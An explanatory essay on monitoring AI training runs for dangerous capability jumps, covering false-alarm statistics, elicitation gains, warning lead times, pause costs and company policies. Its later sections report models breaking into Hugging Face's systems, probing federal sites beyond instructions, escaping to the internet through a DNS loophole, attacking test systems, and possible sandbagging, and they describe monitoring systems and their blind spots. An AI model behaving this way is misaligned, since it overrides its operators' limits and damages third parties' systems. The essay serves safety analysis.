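If those fluctuations follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.4 points, and the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints has a standard deviation of about 0.6. A rise of 1 point from one checkpoint to the next would then happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time, and a rise of 1.8 points about 0.1 per cent of the time.

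A developer can estimate this noise from a single run. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, varying either the starting weights or the order of the data. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between those models were largely the ones that varied most between the last checkpoints of one model. Neighbouring checkpoints can therefore show which tests are noisy, but not necessarily when a run with another seed would gain a particular ability.

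Averaging several checkpoints reduces the noise but delays the response to a real jump. If the fluctuations are independent, an average of four checkpoints has half the standard deviation of one. Changing the score can help more. Heineman and colleagues replaced the share of correct answers with the model's average error on the correct answer, per byte of text. They compared the two scores by dividing the spread between models by the noise within a run. The new score raised this ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on one set of programming problems and from 1.2 to 7.0 on school mathematics problems. More questions don't always help, since 16 of the subjects in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, gave a better ratio than the whole test.

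### Twenty-five false alarms in one run

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long run. Suppose a developer watches for 50 abilities at 500 checkpoints, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per test:

50 × 500 × 0.001 = 25

The developer should expect 25 false alarms. If five of the abilities appear and the monitor catches four of them, 4 of the 29 alarms are correct, or about 14 per cent.

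If the noise followed a bell curve, raising the threshold in the science example from 1.8 to 2.2 points would cut the expected number of false alarms from 25 to 2.5. But loss spikes produce large changes much more often than a bell curve predicts, and so does the switching between shallow and general solutions that Wen and colleagues found in OLMo 3.

The developer could instead require confirmation, for example from the next checkpoint or from a different signal. How much this helps depends on how often whatever caused the false alarm also produces a false confirmation:

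| Chance that a false alarm gets a false confirmation | Expected false alarms per run |
|---|---|
| No confirmation required | 25 |
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 0.025 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 50% | 12.5 |

Errors in neighbouring checkpoints are unlikely to be independent, because a long spike can affect both. Testing the same checkpoint on new questions rules out luck in the choice of questions, but not a temporary disturbance in the model. One spike may also disturb two internal signals together, such as the curvature and the attention patterns. A better pair would be signals that respond to different things, such as an internal measure and the log-probability of correct answers. Howe's combined alarm worked this way when the simple alarm went off in every blocked run.

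Requiring a second reading to confirm a warning can delay the alarm or miss a real jump. If each reading catches a real jump 80 per cent of the time, two independent readings both catch it 64 per cent of the time. If the ability lasts, later checkpoints give the monitor more chances to detect it, so the main drawback is delay.

With small models, a developer can also repeat the run with several seeds. If each run has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of false alarms in at least four runs out of five is about 3 in 100,000. This assumes that false alarms are independent across runs. A change of data or learning rate at a fixed step could cause false alarms in all five runs, so the developer should check alarms against a log of planned changes before counting them.

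### When a spike accompanies real learning

A developer who filters out every disturbance as noise could discard a real warning. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, without weight decay. The networks got the training examples right by about step 300, but began to solve new ones only after more than 100,000 steps, a delayed improvement called grokking. In between, the weights of the last layer repeatedly grew, the loss spiked and the growth stopped. Grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of these cycles. When the researchers increased a small constant that limits the step size in the Adam optimizer, both the spikes and the grokking disappeared.

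*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later traced the spikes to rounding. Once the network is extremely confident in a correct answer, the computer rounds the gradient for that answer to zero. The gradients for the wrong answers remain, but they are tiny, so Adam's average of squared gradients shrinks. These leftover gradients slowly distort the network until it becomes less confident on some examples and their missing gradient returns. Adam divides that gradient by a very small number, which makes the update typically about 50 times larger than the one before, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing. Calculating the loss at higher precision removed the spikes. Yet in modular division, each spike came with a step up in accuracy on new examples.

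Whether such a spike helps depends on the rest of the training procedure. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, corrected the rounding error and compared networks with and without the correction. With weight decay, the spikes only slowed grokking, and average final accuracy on one addition task was 94 per cent without the correction and 100 per cent with it. On another task, without weight decay or a normalising layer before the output, a single spike cut accuracy from 61 to 23 per cent, while the corrected network reached 85 per cent. Barron and colleagues think spikes appear helpful in networks like those Thilak and colleagues used because each spike enlarges the weights. With a normalising layer and no weight decay, larger weights reduce the effect of later steps, much as a lower learning rate would.

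A spike in the loss can come just before a network generalises, or it can wipe out much of what the network has learned, and the loss curve looks similar in both cases. A developer can choose not to count spikes as alarms but still test the first stable checkpoint after each long spike.

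## How much can a model gain after its training run ends?

A developer who could tell every real warning from noise might still be surprised, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its training ends. They write better prompts, connect it to a web browser, let it work for longer, or train it briefly on a narrow task. Only the last of these changes the weights, so in the other cases even a perfect monitor of the training run would have had nothing to detect.

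### Gains measured in training compute

It is hard to compare a prompt that adds ten points on a mathematics test with a browser that adds five on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with the help of some technique, and a model without it would need C′ to match that score. Then

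compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

These estimates come from published results, not new experiments. In one case, a second model picked the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. Training that second model on human judgements of every step, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points. A model pretrained with about 200 times more compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

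Most of the techniques they reviewed were worth more than 5 times the compute, and many more than 20:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
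| Calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and mathematics | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Agent software that searches through possible actions | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, over 67 on harder mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

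The individual figures are unreliable. For one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, the straight-line assumption gives a 1.2 million-fold gain, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some of their estimates look implausibly high. A huge gain may only mean that extra pretraining hardly helps on that test. Researchers also tend to publish comparisons that make their technique look good. The typical gain is more believable than any single estimate, but it describes models from 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later estimated a gain in the same range, about tenfold, for early reasoning models on three science and mathematics tests. Part of that gain comes from RL, which a monitor could at least watch.

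For a model of fixed size, training compute is proportional to the number of steps, so these factors convert roughly into training time. If a model would first manage a task unaided at step 100,000, a technique worth 5 times the compute might let it do the task at step 20,000, and one worth 20 times at step 5,000. This gives only a rough estimate of how far a test without such help can lag behind what a checkpoint could do with it, because the factors come from comparing separately trained models rather than checkpoints of one run.

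### Prompts and tools

Prompting now improves scores on simple tests less than it used to. Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings with an open reasoning model on 198 science questions. Scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, a spread that chance alone could explain. Developers now train models to reason before they answer, which is probably why asking them to do so makes little difference.

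Tools, by contrast, supply something the weights lack. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-weight model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. The calculator did the multiplying, so monitoring Toolformer's circuits would not have shown better multiplication. A model without tools cannot run code or operate a machine, however long it trains, so the compute-equivalent gain has no meaning for those abilities. Davidson and colleagues describe a system, built from copies of GPT-4, that looked up procedures, sent instructions to a liquid-handling robot and synthesised several substances.

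### Agent software

Agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it chooses and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. How much it sees can greatly affect its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. Its standard software used to discard the model's private reasoning after every move and drop the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves instead of deleting them raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

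OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but the benchmark's organisers later saw a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserves its reasoning. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared the 99.9 with Sol's official 7.8, which came from the standard software. With that software, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, so a good part of the apparent jump came from the change of software.

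In other tests, the software matters much less. In February 2026, METR compared its own general-purpose agent software with the products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their models, measuring how long a task each combination could complete. Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in about half of resampled comparisons (50.7 per cent), while OpenAI's Codex beat METR's software in only 14.5 per cent. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses and found pass rates within 8 points of each other, though the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Epoch AI reports that changing the software shifts scores on a popular coding benchmark by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

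These results probably differ mostly because bad software can ruin a score, while good software adds little to decent software. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that the same change of software could also help one model and hurt another. A tester therefore can't choose the best software once and use it for every later model.

### More tokens for each task

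A model can also do better if the tester lets it work longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far larger token budgets than usual. The models could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and in half of the attempts they were told whether each answer was right.

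| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

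The FrontierMath figure rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, because a task counted as solved if any submitted answer was right. A real user often wouldn't know which answer to believe. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Someone breaking into a computer, however, can tell which attempt is right because the break-in either works or fails.

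Hacking also shows the largest gains. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts this at roughly 2 hours for the current frontier with 2.5 million tokens per task, and at 14 hours with 50 million. About 8 per cent of the tasks in its suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Its simulated attack on a corporate-style network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

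Other testers have raised the budget and seen little improvement. METR raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and its preliminary result barely changed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a negligible improvement for one model on a set of hacking problems. METR's starting budget was already three times AISI's lower one, and a longer attempt helps only a model that can use the extra time. AISI finds that newer models gain more than older ones, so a budget that was ample for last year's model may be too small for a checkpoint of the next model.

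### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it happens after the developer's run is over, and someone else may do it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. They estimate that the compute for GPT-4 cost around 50 million dollars, so those shares come to 500,000 and 5,000 dollars. Far more organisations can pay 5,000 dollars than can pay for a frontier run.

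The gains can be large in a narrow field. Minerva, a model with 8 billion weights fine-tuned on scientific text with its mathematical notation intact, outscored a 540-billion-weight model on hard mathematics. Its fine-tuning used an unusually large amount of compute, about 10 per cent of that used in pretraining. Training a small model to imitate a larger one's explanations was worth about tenfold, but this method can't improve the strongest model in existence because there is no better model for it to imitate. Fine-tuning a model on its own checked solutions doesn't have this limit, at least where a program can do the checking.

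### A score that nearly doubled in a week

In late November 2025, a team at Princeton tested Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, where an agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. The model scored 42 per cent with the team's own agent software. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that it did far better in Claude Code. The team checked, and on 3 December they reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the model scored 78 per cent with Claude Code, and 95 per cent once they had corrected the marking of eight tasks and removed one that had become impossible.

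The last 17 points are a correction to the test. The first 36 are a real difference in what the same weights could do, and other Claude models did not all show it:

| Model | Score with the team's software | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 is by far the strongest of the four models in the second column, but it scored below Opus 4.1 in the first. The team isn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work in Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in the team's software may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

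### How large a margin?

A developer can reply that all this is a reason to test better. Testers can give checkpoints the best prompts, tools and budgets available, then act well before the measured ability reaches the dangerous level, to leave a margin for techniques invented later. Davidson and colleagues recommend both steps.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can reliably complete 12-hour hacking tasks, and decides to have safeguards ready at 3 hours, a fourfold margin. It tests a model with 2.5 million tokens per task and measures 2 hours, so its rule doesn't require safeguards yet. But if the model resembles the current frontier models AISI tested, an attacker who uses 50 million tokens per task can complete 14-hour tasks with it. The larger token budget alone, without any new technique, more than uses up the margin. If the developer had tested at 50 million tokens,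 it would have measured 14 hours. The margin would then have had to cover only future techniques, which it is suited to do.

The two parts of the reply depend on each other, and both are burdensome. AISI's main hacking suite has 71 tasks, and attempting each five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 17.75 billion tokens on one checkpoint. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has also usually not learned to follow instructions or use tools, so testing it with agent software would reveal little until someone had fine-tuned it. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a fourfold margin means having safeguards ready about nine months earlier than without one, and a twentyfold margin means about twenty months earlier. Developers will be reluctant to prepare that early without a good reason for the size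 of the margin.

A model that falls well below a capability threshold can sometimes make up the difference through repeated attempts. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time. A model just at that threshold has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance with 100 attempts, which is almost as useful if the user can tell which attempt worked.

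Nobody has a good way to choose the number, because nobody can measure a technique before it exists. How techniques combine is also unknown. Two that are equivalent to 5 and 20 times the compute might together be equivalent to 100 times, or to hardly more than 20 if they fix the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns but had too little data to tell. Larger models often benefit more, so gains measured on small models may understate what a frontier model will get. Gundlach and colleagues had no data on how much more agent software could improve. METR found that two companies' specialised products didn't clearly beat general-purpose software, which is somewhat reassuring, but the result doesn't cover next year's products.

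A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can test it again whenever a better technique appears, but once it has published the weights, it can't take them back. All of these estimates also assume that the model performs as well as it can on tests. It might deliberately underperform, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls sandbagging.

### What a silent alarm leaves open

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent and 38.3 per cent with the same weights. Any measurement of those weights, such as their size or the loss landscape around them, would have given the same value both times. If an alarm for new circuits had stayed silent throughout Sol's training, it could have been correct, but the developer would still have been wrong to infer that the model couldn't play the games.

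The reverse inference is more reliable, because if an alarm goes off and a new circuit has actually formed, later software improvements don't remove the circuit.

Lead times are the harder problem. Howe and others use a particular test to date when an ability appears, and a test that gives the model more help would often produce an earlier date, as Snell and colleagues found with fine-tuning. Suppose an alarm goes off at step 9,000 and the ability shows up in plain testing at step 10,000. If good agent software could already have brought it out at step 8,000, the alarm came 1,000 steps late. To check for this, researchers would have to return to the small runs they use to calibrate their alarms and date each ability again with their strongest elicitation methods.

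## Is there time to act on a warning?

A correct warning helps only if the developer can respond before the model gains the ability. That depends on how long the run lasts and how long it takes to test the model, reach a decision and put safeguards in place.

### Nine days or fifteen hours

In Howe's small models, the alarm typically came 84 per cent of the way through the training that preceded the ability, leaving the last 16 per cent as notice. If the same proportion held in a 90-day pretraining run where a dangerous ability appeared on day 60, the alarm would go off around day 51 and leave about nine days to act. In a five-day RL run where the ability appeared on day 4, it would leave about 15 hours.

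These figures only convert the rule into days. The 84 per cent comes from tiny models learning one ability from artificial text, and nobody appears to have tested it on a frontier model or in RL training.

The developer also wouldn't know on day 51 that the ability would arrive on day 60. In Howe's runs, the ability arrived at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, which here means between day 56 and day 69. A careful developer would plan for the earliest date, which leaves five and a half days to act in the long training run and nine hours in the short one.

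Much of that time would go on finding out whether the alarm was right. The durations in this table are invented:

| | 90-day pretraining run | Five-day RL run |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, if the ability arrives at the typical point | 226 hours | 15 hours |
| Waiting for the next checkpoint to confirm the alarm | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Testing that checkpoint | 48 hours | 14 hours |
| Interpreting the results and deciding | 48 hours | 8 hours |
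| Time left | 118 hours | none (9 hours late) |

If the ability arrived at the early end of the window, the developer would have about a day left in the pretraining run, but in the RL run the decision would come 15 hours too late.

Adding processors can't shorten the testing much, because a model has to write each token before it can write the next. If a model writes 5 million tokens in sequence during an attempt at one of AISI's longer hacking tasks, at 100 tokens a second, the attempt takes about 14 hours. A lower token limit would give a faster answer but might miss the ability.

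A proportional rule also gives the least warning of abilities that appear early. If an ability appeared on day 2, the developer would have less than eight hours' warning, even in a 90-day run.

Snell and colleagues' forecasts from fine-tuned checkpoints might give at least four weeks' notice of an ability that appears on day 60 of a training run. At the ratios they found, a developer could make the forecast somewhere between day 14 and day 32, but only if it had thought to fine-tune for that ability. The predicted date would also have a wide margin of error.

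### A pause stops the clock

Nine days is too short to build most safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training while the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Under the 84 per cent rule, a developer would get two weeks' notice only if the ability arrived on day 89 or later.

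If the developer can pause the run before the ability arrives, it can finish the safeguards during the pause, because the model gets no closer to the ability while training is stopped. The warning then only has to come early enough for the developer to decide to pause. That decision could take a day or two, or a few minutes if the developer has agreed in advance to pause on any alarm.

This makes forecasting a jump less valuable compared with detecting it quickly, at least in pretraining. A model in pretraining only predicts text and can't do anything else until someone runs it. If the developer detects an ability a few hours late, the main risks are that someone could steal the weights or that staff could already be using a recent checkpoint for other work.

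During RL with tools, the model runs code and sends requests while it is learning, so the first sign of a new hacking ability could be an actual break-in. Advance warning therefore matters most in RL, but RL runs are shorter, so a warning that comes the same fraction of a run in advance leaves fewer hours to act.

### What each response costs

Suppose the processors for the 90-day run cost 1 million dollars a day, and the alarm goes off on day 51. The developer could respond in several ways:

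| Response | Main cost | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Test more often | Computing and staff time, with no delay to the run | The same |
| Restrict access to checkpoints | Slower work for staff who use them | A few days' inconvenience |
| Pause for two weeks | Up to 14 million dollars in idle processors, and a later release | The same |
| Change the training data | Possibly a weaker model | Possibly permanent damage |
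| Stop the run for good | About 51 million dollars already spent | The whole model |

A developer could reduce the cost of a pause by giving the processors other work. The pause would still delay the training run, and for a company with close competitors the delay may matter more than the money.

Pausing on every alarm would be impractical at the false-alarm rates worked out earlier. Pausing two weeks for each of 29 alarms would add 406 days to a 90-day run. If the developer instead tests a saved checkpoint after each alarm while the run continues, the alarms need not delay it. The developer could then pause only when the tests can't rule out the ability.

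Pausing on a single unconfirmed alarm might still be worth it. With 4 in 29 alarms correct, a two-week pause costing $14 million pays for itself if pausing on a correct alarm prevents about $100 million of harm. A serious cyberattack could easily do more damage than that. But the developer would pay for every pause, while most of the damage would fall on other people, so a developer that weighs only its own costs will pause too rarely.

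Changing the data, so that the run continues without the texts that seem to teach the ability, is probably the hardest response to get right. By the time of the alarm, the model has already learned from 51 days of the old mixture, and a component such as a previous-token head would already be in place. Chen and colleagues found with BERT that changing the training objective in the middle of a jump produced the worst models. If the ability then fails to appear, the developer can't tell whether the new data prevented it or the alarm was false, so it learns nothing about how far to trust the next alarm.

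Restarting is sometimes practical early in a run, as it was for SmolLM3 after less than three days of training. Restarting on day 51 would be less practical because it would discard about 50 days of training, and the ability would presumably come back if the data were the same.

### What developers must test during a run

Companies have committed more firmly to testing before release than during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian requirements, says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development", but its section on risk analysis sets no interval for these assessments. Before deployment, covered models must undergo evaluations with pass marks the company set in advance.

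OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the stricter requirement for models still in training. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical. The company must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company can meet the Critical requirement on time only if it tests the model during development.

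The framework also divides the decision between a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership, which can accept or reject them. A board committee oversees the process. These steps take up some of the time a warning provides, though they may be sensible for a decision worth millions of dollars. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August.

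Other companies have tied tests to the growth in computation. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods), even in the middle of a run. It also called for tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024 the company lengthened the three-month interval to six. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these policies.

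Intervals like these are long compared with any lead time in Howe's experiments. In a run with a steady pace, total computation grows fourfold between day 20 and day 80. A developer that tested on day 20 and followed only the fourfold rule would discover an ability that appeared on day 60 about three weeks late. With a sixfold rule, the next test would fall on day 120, a month after the run had ended. The multiples are better suited to comparing successive models than to the later part of a single run.

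Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to lighter evaluations at "appropriate trigger points", which they can define by time, computation or stage of development. Because the company chooses the trigger points, it could test every week or whenever an internal alarm goes off, but it could also leave much longer gaps between tests.

Pachocki has proposed a limit based on loss, which would avoid the wait for test results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the broader idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal, which currently binds nobody, would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026),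 a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Anthropic has adopted delays that don't depend on a warning. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. A fixed wait avoids both false alarms and missed warnings, but it delays work by the same amount whether or not anything dangerous is coming.

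### How OpenAI found out about Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI learned of a dangerous ability when an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of its hacking skills. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on anything that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume.

The evidence about Astra, a different model, came while Astra was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that evaluations "over the past few days", together with expert assessments, had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

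Another 25 days passed before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed, on 1 September, that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built a complete attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file.

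If OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have needed almost three times as long as nine days' notice allows. It acted on the weaker finding that it couldn't rule out the ability. Its governance framework describes this as a deliberate policy. That seems to be the only workable standard when a warning gives little notice, although it leads to more unnecessary pauses.

All of this evidence was behavioural. The posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September base the finding on benchmarks and expert assessments, and mention no change in the loss, circuits or loss landscape. They compare Astra with the previous model, Sol, rather than with Astra's own earlier checkpoints, so outsiders can't tell whether its hacking ability jumped or grew steadily. OpenAI detected an ability that Astra already had, so the warning was early only relative to the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates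 the release to 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

The company slowed down, by its own account at "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It paused RL on the latest models it intended to deploy for two weeks. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still waiting when that run resumed. Meanwhile, the company continued smaller training runs under stricter controls.

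Those weeks were useful partly because much of the work had started earlier. In a trap modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the pretraining. A developer that began such work only after the warning could not have finished it in 27 days.

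### Pauses that followed an incident

OpenAI's other pauses that year also followed something a model had done. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model built to work on one task for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

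In late September OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer. Its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they obtained only public information. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

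Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) gives a different trigger for the pause, a model that reached the internet during RL through a loophole in DNS, the system that translates web addresses. Forkast reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Only Forkast reports that last figure. If it is right, a developer should allow for hours between deciding to stop a run and stopping it.

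A developer may also notice a sign and not act on it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Those signals showed what a model was doing, which is easier to explain to a manager than a rise in one attention head's previous-token score. The case for a pause is obvious after a real break-in. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company will sometimes slow down without an incident, but that was a planned postponement, not a response to an uncertain alarm during a run.

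### Has any developer acted on an internal signal?

As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it paused or changed a run because a circuit or the loss landscape suggested a new ability was coming. Developers do act on internal readings for other reasons, such as the instability that led to the K2-Horizon team's rollbacks.

OpenAI's new monitoring system comes closest. It begins with activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The investigators look for signs such as unauthorised access or stolen data. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as Sol. After a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is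 false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI is using internal signals to make decisions about training runs, under a much faster rule than any in its capability testing. But the classifiers detect conduct, so they would not flag a model that had just become able to break into a hardened server but hadn't tried to.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed to generate the text it covers, and uses it throughout its tool-based RL runs. Measuring attention patterns at each saved checkpoint would take far less computation, so computation is probably not what keeps developers from using internal forecasts. They lack a precursor that has been shown to predict hacking or any comparable ability.

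OpenAI may be able to look for an early warning sign in Astra's checkpoints, if it kept enough of them. It could test each checkpoint for hacking ability to find when the skill appeared, then check whether any internal measure had changed earlier. A single run wouldn't be enough to estimate a false-alarm rate, but it could provide a candidate sign to test on the next model.
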